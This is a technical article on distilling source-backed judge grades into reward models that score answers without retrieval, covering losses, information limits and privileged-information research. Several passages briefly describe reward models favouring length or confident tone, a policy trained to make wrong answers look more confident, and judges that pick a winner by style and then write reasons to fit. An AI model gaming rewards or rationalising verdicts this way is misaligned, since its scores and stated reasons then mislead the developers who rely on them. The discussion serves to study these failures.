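# Training a retrieval-free reward model on judgements made with retrieved sources

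## How a reward model is trained on judgements made with sources

A reward model is a model that takes a query and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers of language models use these scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers. In reinforcement learning from a learned reward, the policy writes several answers to each query, the reward model scores them, and a change to the policy's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely next time. The usual objective, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives in its standard form, maximises the average of

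r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the query, y the policy's answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ a frozen reference copy, normally the policy as it stood before this training. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from that copy, with weight β. Apart from this penalty, r is the only training signal. If r is higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one, training makes the policy more likely to give the wrong one.

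Reward models were first trained on human comparisons of answers, which are expensive to collect. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard practice is now to use a large language model as the judge. The judge reads the query and the answers and gives a grade or picks the better answer, and a smaller reward model is trained to reproduce its verdicts. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation.

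A judge that relies only on its own memory will misgrade some answers about things it does not know. One remedy is to search for documents on each query and add them to the judge's input. The judge, called the supervisor, grades the answer using these sources, and the reward model learns to predict the grade from the query and answer alone. The sources are privileged information, meaning that only the supervisor receives them.

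It is unclear what the reward model learns from this training. It may have stored facts from the sources in its weights (absorption). It may have learned to use facts that its weights already held, its parametric knowledge (elicitation). Or it may have picked up surface cues that correlate with correct answers, such as length or a confident tone. Any of the three can raise a test score, but their effects differ on an unfamiliar query, one whose answer lies outside the model's parametric knowledge.

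### From query to score

An example query is "What is the founding year of the Tarnbrook Agricultural Institute?" The institute is invented and meant to be obscure. Its obscurity matters because models often fail to store rarely mentioned entities well enough in their weights, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy.

Developers first collect queries, typically tens of thousands, including the one about the institute. The policy, or a mix of models, answers each query several times. Suppose one answer gives 1911, which is right, and another gives 1924. A retrieval system searches for the institute and returns a page of county history and an old annual report, both of which give the date as 1911.

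Next, the supervisor grades the answers, using the query, the two documents and a set of instructions. These instructions can be strict. Under the labelling prompt in *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, the supervisor must search the web for every entity it checks and must not rely on its own knowledge alone. The output is a source-backed label, which may be a grade for each answer (1 and 0), a preference for the first answer over the second, or a written critique that ends in a verdict.

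The documents are then dropped from the training set, which keeps only the query, the answers and the label. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until its output matches the label. After that, the reward model can score any query and answer without a search.

Removing the documents changes the task as well as the input. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) includes prompts for both tasks. One asks a model to check a claim strictly against a supplied document, and the other asks it to check the same claim from general knowledge. The supervisor has the first task, which is reading comprehension. It finds the year in the annual report and compares it with the claim. The reward model has the second task. Nothing in its input indicates whether 1911 or 1924 is correct, so any basis for preferring one has to come from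 its weights.

### What the losses pass on

The form of the label determines the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. The loss determines how much of the supervisor's judgement the reward model learns.

For preferences the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the preferred answer y⁺ beats the rejected answer y⁻, and penalises the model when that probability is low:

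−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model starts out with a score of 0.4 for the 1911 answer and 0.9 for the 1924 answer, it gives the right answer, 1911, a 38% chance of being preferred. The loss is then 0.97, and training raises the first score and lowers the second. The loss uses only which answer was preferred, and Zhou and colleagues object that it ignores how strong the preference is. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a score of 0.9 for one answer has no fixed meaning on its own.

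Grades carry more information than comparisons. With a numerical grade g, training can minimise the squared error (r(x, y) − g)², as *Reward-RAG* (2024) does for a reward model that rates how relevant a document is to a question. Zhou and colleagues apply squared error to pairs, so that the gap between the reward model's two scores matches the gap between the supervisor's two grades. For a yes-or-no verdict, where g is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the natural loss is cross-entropy, −g log p − (1 − g) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to train small classifiers on a model's internal activations.

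The grade g can be any value between 0 and 1. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes getting a fractional grade from a judge by ending the prompt just before the answer, reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and applying σ to the difference of their logarithms. A supervisor that puts 0.90 on "Yes" and 0.05 on "No" gives a grade of about 0.95. If the county history gave 1911 and the annual report gave 1912, the grade might be near 0.6, and the reward model would learn both the verdict and its uncertainty, but not the reason for the uncertainty.

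A generative reward model writes criteria or a critique before its verdict, whereas a scalar reward model returns only a number. The simplest way to train a generative reward model is to reward it whenever its final verdict is right. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training this way raised the accuracy of the model's verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the accuracy of its judgements on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Chen and colleagues argue that such a model can choose a winner by length or style and then write reasons to fit.

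Copying the supervisor's critiques word for word has a different problem. Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that a student can reproduce a text only from information in its own input. They therefore hide the preference label and the competing answer from their teacher model, because the student won't have them. Sources raise the same problem, since a critique containing "the annual report gives 1911" teaches a model with no annual report to write sentences about annual reports. Liu and Wang's rule is slightly too strong, because a model can also draw on its weights, but how far it can do so here is in dispute.

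A token-level divergence is the subtler tool. The reward model writes its own critique, and at every word the loss compares its probabilities for the next word with those of a teacher that has the privileged information. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, minimise the average over positions t of

KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t, z) )

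KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. π is the judge itself, s_t consists of the query, the answers and the critique so far, and z is a human annotator's short rationale for the preference, which the student never receives. The words that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the text in the sample but accounted for 44.4% of the loss. The resulting judges beat judges trained on verdicts alone by 2 to 9 points on subjective tasks, but were only competitive on objective tasks, where the criterion is clear and the difficulty is in applying it.

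So this loss seems to teach a reward model what to check more readily than what is true. A model trained this way might well learn to write "check the founding year" without learning the year. Chen and colleagues say much the same of their own privileged signal, a reference list of criteria that only the teacher reads. They say it shapes the structure of the evaluation but does not verify its conclusions. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) also trains a student to write grading criteria, using a teacher that has a reference answer while the student sees only the question. None of the three studies tested retrieved documents. If a document contains the answer, much more of the loss might fall on the year itself.

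When the supervisor is larger than the reward model, the two differ in both size and access to sources. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) offers a way to separate these effects. It splits the difference between teacher and student into the change in the teacher when it gains the reference, and the difference between the teacher without the reference and the student. For a supervisor with sources, the first part is what the documents added, and the second is what a larger model would have taught without them.

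### Distillation with nothing withheld

That second part is large, and two systems show it on its own. Zhou and colleagues distilled GPT-4o into Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, using 10,000 instructions and no outside sources. Before this training, the small model, prompted as a judge, picked the better answer 57.3% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Bradley-Terry training on GPT-4o's preferences raised that to 70.3%, and their full method raised it to 79.5%. GPT-4o scored 82.4%.

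In the same experiment, GPT-4o scored 48.2% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style can sway a reward model, and its Bradley-Terry student scored 13.6%. Guessing gives 50%. The student had evidently learned a preference that was much weaker in its teacher. Zhou and colleagues blame training pairs that differ in length, format and style all at once. They instead have the teacher correct a bad answer with the smallest possible edit, so that the pair differs only in what makes one answer better. The full method reached 32.2%, which is better but still well below guessing. The two Tarnbrook answers are already such a pair, since they differ only in the year, but a reward model that lacks the fact has no basis for choosing between them.

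*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the recommender system of the shopping platform Taobao. Its judge has several evaluators, one for each aspect of quality, and a reviewer that merges their findings into three tiers. The RecGPT team found this judge too slow for reinforcement learning and its three tiers too coarse, so they took the judge's weights, replaced the word-predicting output with a single score, and trained the resulting model to score each output above all outputs in lower tiers. This listwise loss worked better than scoring each output separately: people rated 40.7% of the final system's explanations as high quality, against 37.6% with separate scoring. Here too the reward model is given the same text as the judge. Under that condition, a small or fast model can evidently learn much of a judge's skill.

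### Two neighbouring designs

Some reward models are still given sources when they score answers. The scoring function in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) takes the retrieved context as part of its input. The reward model in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) allows prompts of 20,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for the documents. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a verifier compares every answer with cached web pages and returns 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. A model of this kind needs to interpret sources accurately, but it doesn't need to have the facts stored in its weights.

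*RAG-Star* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) belongs with the reward models that still use retrieved sources when scoring, although its training resembles the pipeline described above. The system answers complicated questions by exploring chains of sub-questions. To get a cheaper scorer than GPT-4o-mini, Jiang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade intermediate answers with the help of a retrieval system, then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the grades. Each grade describes how an answer relates to the retrieved documents: 3 if they agree, 2 if they conflict, and 1 if the documents cannot settle the matter. In use, the system still fetches five documents for each sub-question, and the fine-tuned model scores the answer against them.

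Jiang and colleagues also removed the documents from the scoring step. The share of outputs containing the correct answer fell from 75% to 67% with Llama as the policy, and from 84% to 78% with GPT-4o. This is weak evidence about a reward model trained to work without documents, because the test used only 100 questions and the scorer had no such training.

Source-backed preferences can also train the policy directly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *RbtAct* (2026) describes as working without fitting a separate reward model. The DPO loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) in place of the score r(x, y), so each preference acts on the policy's probabilities. *Train for Truth* includes a DPO run of this kind on preferences about factuality. Such a run may show whether source-backed labels change what a policy writes, but it produces no separate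 scorer to examine.

### Why drop the sources, and what "use" means

The main reason to train a reward model that works without retrieval is to save time. The reinforcement learning runs in *Train for Truth* used 16 queries per step with 8 answers each, typically for 2,000 steps, so a typical run had 256,000 answers to score. Vazhentsev and colleagues estimate that retrieval adds hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, and a long answer contains many claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a training step takes 127 seconds with a search-free reward and 1,056 seconds with one that looks claims up.

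The argument for dropping retrieval is weaker when the queries are fixed in advance, because one can search once per query and store the pages. *Train for Truth* did this, though a 32-billion-parameter verifier still had to read the pages for every answer. Dropping retrieval also does not remove its errors. If the search returns the wrong institute, the supervisor's label is wrong, and the reward model learns from that label.

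Small models also seem to search poorly. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested search-enabled models on 6,137 political claims. GPT-4o reached 77% accuracy and the smaller GPT-4o mini 61%. With curated context, they reached 92% and 84%, so the gap halved. These models are old, and part of the gap will come from judgement rather than search, but the result fits the pipeline, where the large model does the searching.

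A retrieval-free reward model can score answers during reinforcement learning, pick the best of several samples for a user, or monitor a deployed model and flag doubtful answers. Liu and Wang test their reward model in the first two roles. To pick among samples, the reward model only has to rank answers to the same query correctly, which Bradley-Terry training teaches it to do. A monitor has to judge a single answer, so its scores need a fixed meaning, and grades are better training labels for that. If developers run reinforcement learning on the same queries that the supervisor labelled, the facts that the reward model has absorbed could be enough, because its training data already included the Tarnbrook question with its answer marked. But a monitor has to handle questions that no one has looked up.

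## What the reward model can learn in principle

Without the sources, two training cases can give the reward model the same input but have different grades, so no setting of its weights can match both. The loss determines what it should predict for that input.

### The best prediction without the sources

With x and y again the query and the answer, let S be the sources and T the supervisor's grade. With squared error, the expected loss of a score r splits into two parts:

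E[ (r − T)² | x, y ] = ( r − E[T | x, y] )² + Var(T | x, y)

Training can change only r, so the score with the lowest expected squared error is E[T | x, y], the average grade over all the cases that look the same to the reward model. The error that remains is the variance of T among those cases. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish one obscure institute from another, and the policy gets the founding year right on 30% of such questions. The best score for every answer is then 0.3, which leaves an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 that a supervisor with access to the institute's annual report would not have.

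Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, divide the variance further. They study an agent that predicts whether its own action will succeed, before an evaluator checks the action against information that the agent lacks. In the notation used here, their result is

Var(T | x, y) = E[ Var(T | x, y, S) | x, y ] + Var( E[T | x, y, S] | x, y )

The term with S inside the variance measures the randomness that persists even when the supervisor has the sources, for example when it grades the same answer differently on different runs. Zhang and colleagues call the other term the privileged-information gap. Developers can reduce the randomness by averaging several gradings of the same answer, but this doesn't reduce the gap. If the supervisor is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same grade for the same input, only the gap remains.

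With log loss (the cross-entropy used for yes-or-no verdicts), the smallest achievable loss is the conditional entropy H(T | x, y), the uncertainty about the grade given the query and answer. If the supervisor is deterministic, the sources remove all of that uncertainty, so

H(T | x, y) = I(T; S | x, y)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the sources add about the grade once the query and answer are known. In the 30% example it is 0.88 bits, out of a maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no grade.

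The token-level divergence has the same kind of limit. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) analyses a student trained to match the next-word probabilities of a teacher that has a reference solution. It proves that the best student outputs the teacher's probabilities averaged over the references consistent with the student's own input, and that the remaining loss is again a conditional mutual information. The averaged probabilities are at least as uncertain as the teacher's are on average. For example, if the teacher puts nearly all its probability on the year 1911, a student without that fact should still spread its probability over many years.

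*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. In its example, the task is to write a string of bits that are all equal. The student picks each bit at random and nearly always fails. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's own string and writes that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. The student can't predict the last bit before it appears, so it can only learn to match the teacher's average behaviour, which is to write 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The student already does this, so training leaves it unchanged.

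### Why a fixed corpus leaves no gap

The limit that these results place on a reward model without sources disappears if the document collection never changes, the retrieval system always returns the same pages for the same query, and the supervisor is deterministic. S is then a function of x. The Tarnbrook query always leads to the same county history and annual report, and the supervisor always gives the same grade to the answer 1911. The variance of T given x and y is zero, and so is the mutual information. With unlimited data and capacity, a reward model could learn the whole mapping from queries and answers to grades and predict every grade correctly without reading a document.

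Both calculations are correct, but they average over different things. The error of 0.21 came from assuming that the model can't tell institutes apart. But the query names the institute, so a model that had learned every institute's founding year would have no uncertainty left. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gap vanishes if and only if the expected grade with the sources in view is a function of x and y alone.

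*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about a language model that learns from a copy of itself with a reference solution. The paper proves that the student's remaining loss equals the mutual information between the next word and the reference, and calls this loss irreducible whatever the student's capacity. Yet its training set has one reference per question, so by the argument above the mutual information should be zero. The paper gets a positive value by treating the reference as uncertain to the student, which can neither see nor derive it. This describes a student that has memorised nothing. But the paper also argues that individual training steps push the weights towards encoding the link from each question to its reference, and a student that had fully learned these links would have no loss on the training questions. So the loss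 is irreducible only for a student that doesn't memorise. Yang, Qin and colleagues treat the memorised link as a harmful leak because they want a model that reasons for itself. In a reward model, the link from the Tarnbrook query to 1911 would be an absorbed fact, which may be what the developers want.

If the contents of the corpus, C, are treated as unknown, the reward model can learn about them from the training data D. The best score is then E[T | x, y, D], given the model's prior knowledge, and the remaining log loss for a deterministic supervisor is I(T; C | x, y, D). This loss is zero for a fact that the training data determine, and unchanged for a fact they give no information about. The reward model is therefore limited by the amount of data, its own capacity, and the facts that no training example reveals.

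Capacity is probably the least serious of the three limits at the usual scale. If 50,000 training queries each depend on a different 10-bit fact, the facts total 500,000 bits. A model with three billion 16-bit weights has 48 billion bits of raw storage, although it can't use all of that for new facts. Capacity would be a more serious limit if the model had to learn the contents of the whole web.

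The assumption of a fixed corpus also fails for some queries. For example, the right answer to "Who directs the institute?" can change over time. At best, the reward model can learn the answer that was right when the supervisor searched.

### Four kinds of query

How much of the reward model's learning transfers to a new case depends on how that case relates to the training set. In the easiest case, the query was in the training set and only the answers are new, as happens in reinforcement learning on the labelled queries. Suppose the query asks when an institute was founded, and the supervisor gave 1 to an answer of 1911 and 0 to an answer of 1924. The reward model can then give a high score to a longer answer that contains 1911. It can also reject 1908, which the supervisor never graded, because an institute has only one founding year. But if all the training answers to that query were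 wrong, the model has only learned to reject those years, and it has no basis for preferring 1911 to another year that never came up.

A new query, such as "Was the Tarnbrook Agricultural Institute founded before the First World War?", may instead depend on a fact that appeared in training. The model can in principle score answers to this query correctly, but only if its weights store the founding year in a form it can use for other questions. A model that has only learned to give the text "1911" a high score after one particular question can't use that to score answers to this one. Both kinds of model fit the training examples equally well, so the developers can't tell from the training loss which one they have. Experiments are needed to show which kind training usually produces.

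Judging answers to some new queries depends more on a general rule than on a particular fact. For example, an answer might say that an institute was founded in 1911 and awarded its first diplomas in 1905. A reward model can learn to penalise this contradiction from graded answers about other institutes. Rules transfer well because every training example that involves a rule is evidence for it, and the rule applies to any number of new queries.

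Elicitation works the same way. "Compare the answer with what you can recall" is a general rule, and a reward model that learns it will improve on every fact already in its weights, including facts that never came up in training. But "prefer the longer answer" is also a general rule, and it transfers just as easily. The labels favour the better rule only on examples where the two rules disagree, so the training set needs pairs in which the longer answer is wrong and the shorter one is right.

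Finally, the query may be about an unseen fact, such as the founding year of a second obscure institute that is missing from both the training set and the model's weights. The Tarnbrook grades are almost no help here. The model may have learned that most agricultural institutes were founded between 1880 and 1930, so it can mark down an answer of 1650. But it has no basis for choosing between 1911 and 1924, and a larger model or a better loss wouldn't change that. Its score will reflect whatever default it has learned for unfamiliar queries.

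### How little a grade carries

Even when a query is in the training set, the grades may not reveal the answer. Suppose that, as far as the reward model can tell, the founding year is equally likely to be any of 1,000 values. Learning the year then takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The policy guesses a year at random, and the supervisor marks the guess right or wrong. A "correct" provides all 10 bits, but it occurs once in 1,000 guesses. A "wrong" eliminates one year out of 1,000, which is worth 0.0014 bits. The average is

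0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

which is about a thousandth of the fact.

If the policy makes eight random guesses per query, the chance that at least one is right is 0.8%. Over 50,000 such queries, the training set would contain the right founding year for about 400, although the supervisor had looked up all 50,000. Almost all the information the supervisor read would be lost because it recorded only the grades.

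Policies usually do better than random guessing. If each answer has a 30% chance of being right, a grade carries 0.88 bits, and at least one of eight independent answers will be right 94% of the time. Grades are therefore informative on questions the policy sometimes gets right, and carry almost no information on questions it almost never gets right. This is a problem if the policy and the reward model learned from similar text, because the facts missing from the reward model will tend to be ones the policy never produces.

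Developers can get around this by adding an answer written from the sources to each query's training examples, which guarantees at least one "correct" label. Selecting pairs has a similar effect. If the training set keeps only pairs with exactly one right answer, the pair of 1911 and 1924 provides 9 bits by narrowing 1,000 years to two, and the preference supplies the last bit. But a reward model gets the 9 bits only if it learns how the pairs were chosen, because the Bradley-Terry loss directly compares 1911 with 1924 and leaves out the other 998 years.

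Finer grades help somewhat. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts an upper limit of k bits per query on the relevant information in k sampled answers with right-or-wrong rewards. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, whereas a written comment of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry about 17,600. These two figures are also upper limits, and most of the bits in a comment encode its choice of words. For the Tarnbrook query, a critique containing "the annual report gives 1911" provides all 10 bits at once, whichever year the policy guessed.

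A generative reward model that learns to reproduce critiques therefore has a far better chance of absorbing facts than one that learns from grades. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that learning to predict critiques can shape a policy's internal representations in directions that a sparse reward barely affects. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* gives a reason for caution. When a model learns from a reward, the useful signal separates cleanly from the noise because only relevant features correlate with the reward. When it learns by imitating a text, nothing marks which parts are relevant, so it has to absorb the irrelevant parts too.

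Applying Liu and Wang's rule to sources would delete the clause about the annual report. This would make the critique easier to learn, but would also remove the most efficient way of getting 1911 into the weights.

### What an average score hides

Accuracy on a mixed test set doesn't show which kind of learning took place. Suppose a test set has 1,000 queries, each with one right and one wrong answer. For 600 of them, the reward model's weights already held the relevant fact before training, and it agrees with the supervisor on 95%. For another 150, it learned the fact in training and agrees on 90%. The other 250 depend on facts it has never seen, and it agrees on 50%. In total it agrees on 570 + 135 + 125 = 830 queries, or 83%, which is a decent score even though it is guessing on a quarter of the test set.

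A model with the same starting knowledge could also reach 83% without absorbing any new facts. It might agree on 97% of the 600 facts it had already learned, because training made it better at using them, and on 62% of the other 400, because it scores detailed, confident answers higher and these are right more often. On queries about the 150 facts the first model absorbed, the first model scores 90% and the second 62%. On entirely unfamiliar queries, the first falls to 50%, while the second stays at 62% only as long as the policy's wrong answers remain less detailed and confident than its right ones. Training the policy on the second model's scores rewards it for making wrong answers more detailed and confident.

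To tell the models apart, an evaluator has to sort the test queries before scoring them. Asking the model each question without documents before reward training gives a rough idea of what it already knew, and searching the training set shows which facts it could have learned there. Neither check is perfect. For example, a model may fail to recall a fact that it could still recognise in someone else's answer.

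### Learning using privileged information

The theory of privileged information goes back to Vapnik and Vashist (2009). They compared the extra information to a good teacher's explanations, which help a pupil learn but are not available in the exam. The extra information need not be technical. *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013) reports an experiment in which Vapnik gave a classifier of handwritten digits poetic descriptions of the training images, and these helped more than higher-resolution versions of the images.

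Vapnik and Vashist worked with support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. When no boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the method gives each example a slack value, which measures how far it falls on the wrong side. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) explains that if an oracle supplied the ideal slack values, the error above the optimum would shrink in proportion to 1/N for N examples instead of 1/√N, so 100 examples could be as useful as 10,000. No such oracle exists, so Vapnik and Vashist's algorithm, SVM+, estimates the slack values from the privileged information. According to *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023), their proof of faster learning requires the class of functions on the privileged information to be low-dimensional.

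In SVM+, privileged information indicates which training examples are difficult. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Lapin, Hein and Schiele, 2013) shows that an ordinary support vector machine can always reproduce the SVM+ solution if each training example has a suitable weight. Sources can also indicate difficulty in the reward pipeline. If the county history and the annual report disagree about the year, a grade near 0.6 in effect reduces the example's influence on the reward model, but a weight can't convey that the year was 1911.

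Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, extended the idea beyond support vector machines. In their method, generalized distillation, a teacher learns to predict the labels from the privileged information alone. A student with only the ordinary input then learns from a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's predicted probabilities, called soft labels. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that the student can learn faster this way if the teacher's task is simple enough to learn from few examples and if soft labels are easier to learn from than hard ones. They assume the second condition, reasoning that a probability carries more information than a yes or no. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, object that this assumption is strong and hard to satisfy in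 general.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues also ran four small simulations, with 200 training examples of 50 features each, which are more instructive than the general argument. The table gives test accuracy for a model that uses the privileged information, a model that never had it, and a distilled student.

| Privileged information | With it in use | Never had it | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
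| Exact distance of each example from the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Noise-free versions of the student's noisy features | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the simulations, distillation worked when the privileged information pointed to one rule that held for every example, and failed when the information was specific to each example and the student could not reconstruct it. An annual report that settles one query about one institute is much more like the second case. The simulations tested only new examples, though, so they don't cover a reward model that scores answers to its own training queries, where memorising the example-specific information would help.

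*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation in language models, makes nearly the same distinction. It treats privileged information as safe if the student can reconstruct it from the information it has when deployed, and harmful if the student must presuppose or memorise it. This rule is sensible for a policy that has to reason through new problems, but too strict for a reward model, which may need to memorise founding years and can benefit from doing so if the same queries come up again.

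*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that earlier work often conflated. The potential of privileged information is the difference in error between a model that always has it and one that never does. The realization is how much of that difference remains in a model that had the information only in training. A positive potential is necessary for a gain but doesn't guarantee one, because converting the teacher into a model that works without the information could discard everything the teacher learned. Testing a supervisor with and without its documents therefore measures the potential. A small difference would be a bad sign for the reward model, but a large one wouldn't show how much of the benefit the reward model would keep.

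Provodin and colleagues doubt that much of this potential is realized. They repeated the simulation with distances from the boundary and found that the student's lead over a model without privileged information fell from 8 points at 200 examples to nothing at 2,000. In other published experiments, the gap closed when they trained the ordinary model for longer or replaced the privileged information with a constant. On four real datasets, from fields including e-commerce, healthcare and aeronautics, the leading methods did no better than a model trained without privileged information.

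The lead fades, as the derivation of E[T | x, y] would lead us to expect. If the labels are the same either way, privileged information can't change the best prediction from the ordinary input, and can only help a model reach it with fewer examples. In the reward pipeline, however, the sources change the labels. A supervisor without documents might believe that the institute dates from 1924 and grade accordingly, and training the reward model on more of its labels would only reinforce the mistake. So the scepticism of Provodin and colleagues applies to the claim that sources make a reward model learn faster, but applies much less to the claim that they give it better labels.

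### When a very predictive feature hurts

Online shops face a problem similar to the reward model's. Clicks are an excellent predictor of purchases, but a shop has to rank its products before anyone can click. *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) trained a teacher on both ordinary features and privileged ones such as clicks, then trained a student to predict the teacher's scores from the ordinary features alone. Unlike the teacher in generalized distillation, this one receives all of the student's inputs, just as a supervisor with sources has all the information the reward model has.

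They tested this on three public ranking datasets, hiding the features that correlated best with the label. Ranking quality, on a measure where 1 is a perfect order, rose from 0.517 to 0.566 on the Yahoo dataset, from 0.402 to 0.417 on Istella and from 0.241 to 0.252 on Web30k. A teacher without the privileged features improved its student by 1% on Yahoo and did not improve it on the other two. Generalized distillation improved ranking quality by 7.7% on Yahoo but reduced it by 5.4% on Istella and 15% on Web30k, because its teacher had too little information.

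On Amazon's search logs, the student's quality was only loosely related to the teacher's. All figures are relative to a model trained without distillation, which scores 1.

| Teacher's privileged feature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Added to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

Data on what customers put in their carts more than doubled the teacher's score, but its student did slightly worse than the student of a teacher given only each product's position on the page. The student trained on all three privileged teachers at once did best, with a score of 1.112.

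Yang and colleagues tested whether a privileged feature can be too predictive by making an artificial one and varying how closely it matched the label. As the match got closer, the student first improved and then got worse. The labels contained random noise, as purchases do. A moderately predictive feature helps the teacher smooth out this noise, but a feature that predicts the label almost perfectly also predicts the noise, which the teacher then passes on to the student. At the extreme, the teacher repeats the raw labels, and the student does no better than if it had trained on them directly.

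A linear model makes the trade-off explicit. Let the label be x·w + u·v + ε, where x holds the student's features, u holds hidden features that are independent of x, and ε is noise with variance σ². The teacher sees x and some part z of the hidden features, with coefficients v_z. There are n labelled examples and m unlabelled ones, which the teacher labels for the student. Apart from a small remainder, the expected squared error in the student's estimate of w is

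d_x (σ² + |v|² − |v_z|²) / (n − d_x − d_z − 1) + d_x |v_z|² / (n + m − d_x − 1)

where d_x and d_z are the numbers of ordinary and privileged features. Whatever variation z explains moves from the left-hand fraction to the right-hand one, where the unlabelled examples help to average it out. But each extra privileged feature also raises d_z, which shrinks the denominator on the left, because the teacher has one more coefficient to estimate from the same n examples. In their simulation σ is 15 and v runs from 10 down to 1. Adding the last and weakest feature reduces the unexplained variance only from 226 to 225. By the left-hand fraction alone, that makes the student worse unless n exceeds d_x by more than about 236.

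The formula also supports an objection by Provodin and colleagues, who attribute most of the improvement to the unlabelled data. If m is zero, the two denominators are almost equal, and moving variance from one fraction to the other gains nothing. But on the public datasets, a teacher without privileged features labelled the same unlabelled examples, and its student barely improved. The gain seems to need both unlabelled data and privileged features such as clicks, which are a fair substitute for the missing purchase labels. A supervisor with a search engine can use both, because it sees retrieved sources and can grade as many new answers as the developers can pay for.

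A retrieved page that states the answer is about as predictive as a privileged feature can be. On unfamiliar queries, it makes the grades swing between 0 and 1 where a model without the fact should predict 0.3, and a reward model learning general rules has to average out these swings like any other noise. Memorising the noise in shopping data is useless because it changes from one purchase to the next, but memorising that the institute was founded in 1911 can help the next time someone asks.

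## How much judges gain from seeing sources

Testing the same judge with and without sources measures the potential of privileged information, in Bokov and colleagues' sense, but not how much of that potential remains after training. Two of the papers below also trained reward models and provide some evidence on this.

### Legal answers with a reference in view

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, made the most detailed comparison. They collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal queries, each with a reference answer. Five general-purpose language models judged which answer in each pair was better, once with only the query and the two answers, and once with the reference as well. The tasks fall into five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (extracting a timeline from a case), analysis (weighing evidence), decision (predicting a sentence)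 and writing (drafting an indictment). The table gives overall accuracy, then the change at each level in percentage points when the judge had the reference.

| Judge | Without | With | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | +3.1 | +8.8 | +2.0 | +8.6 | +2.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% | +1.1 | +2.6 | +1.9 | +9.1 | −5.2 |
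| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% | +6.4 | +9.0 | +4.5 | +15.0 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% | +14.1 | +12.1 | +2.8 | +8.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% | +10.6 | +6.4 | +0.8 | +5.6 | −3.2 |

The reference helped every judge overall, but the size of the gain depended on the task. The largest average gain was on decisions, and the benchmark's scoring explains some of it. Of the 296 decision pairs, 137 concern the length of a sentence, and the benchmark grades those answers by how many months they are from the reference, so a judge who has the reference only needs to subtract. Gains on analysis were small, perhaps because a judge can find many faults in an argument just by reading it. Two judges got worse on writing, by about four and six pairs out of 124, which could be chance. But the reference might also lead a judge to mark down a good draft for being different, since there are many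 good ways to draft an indictment.

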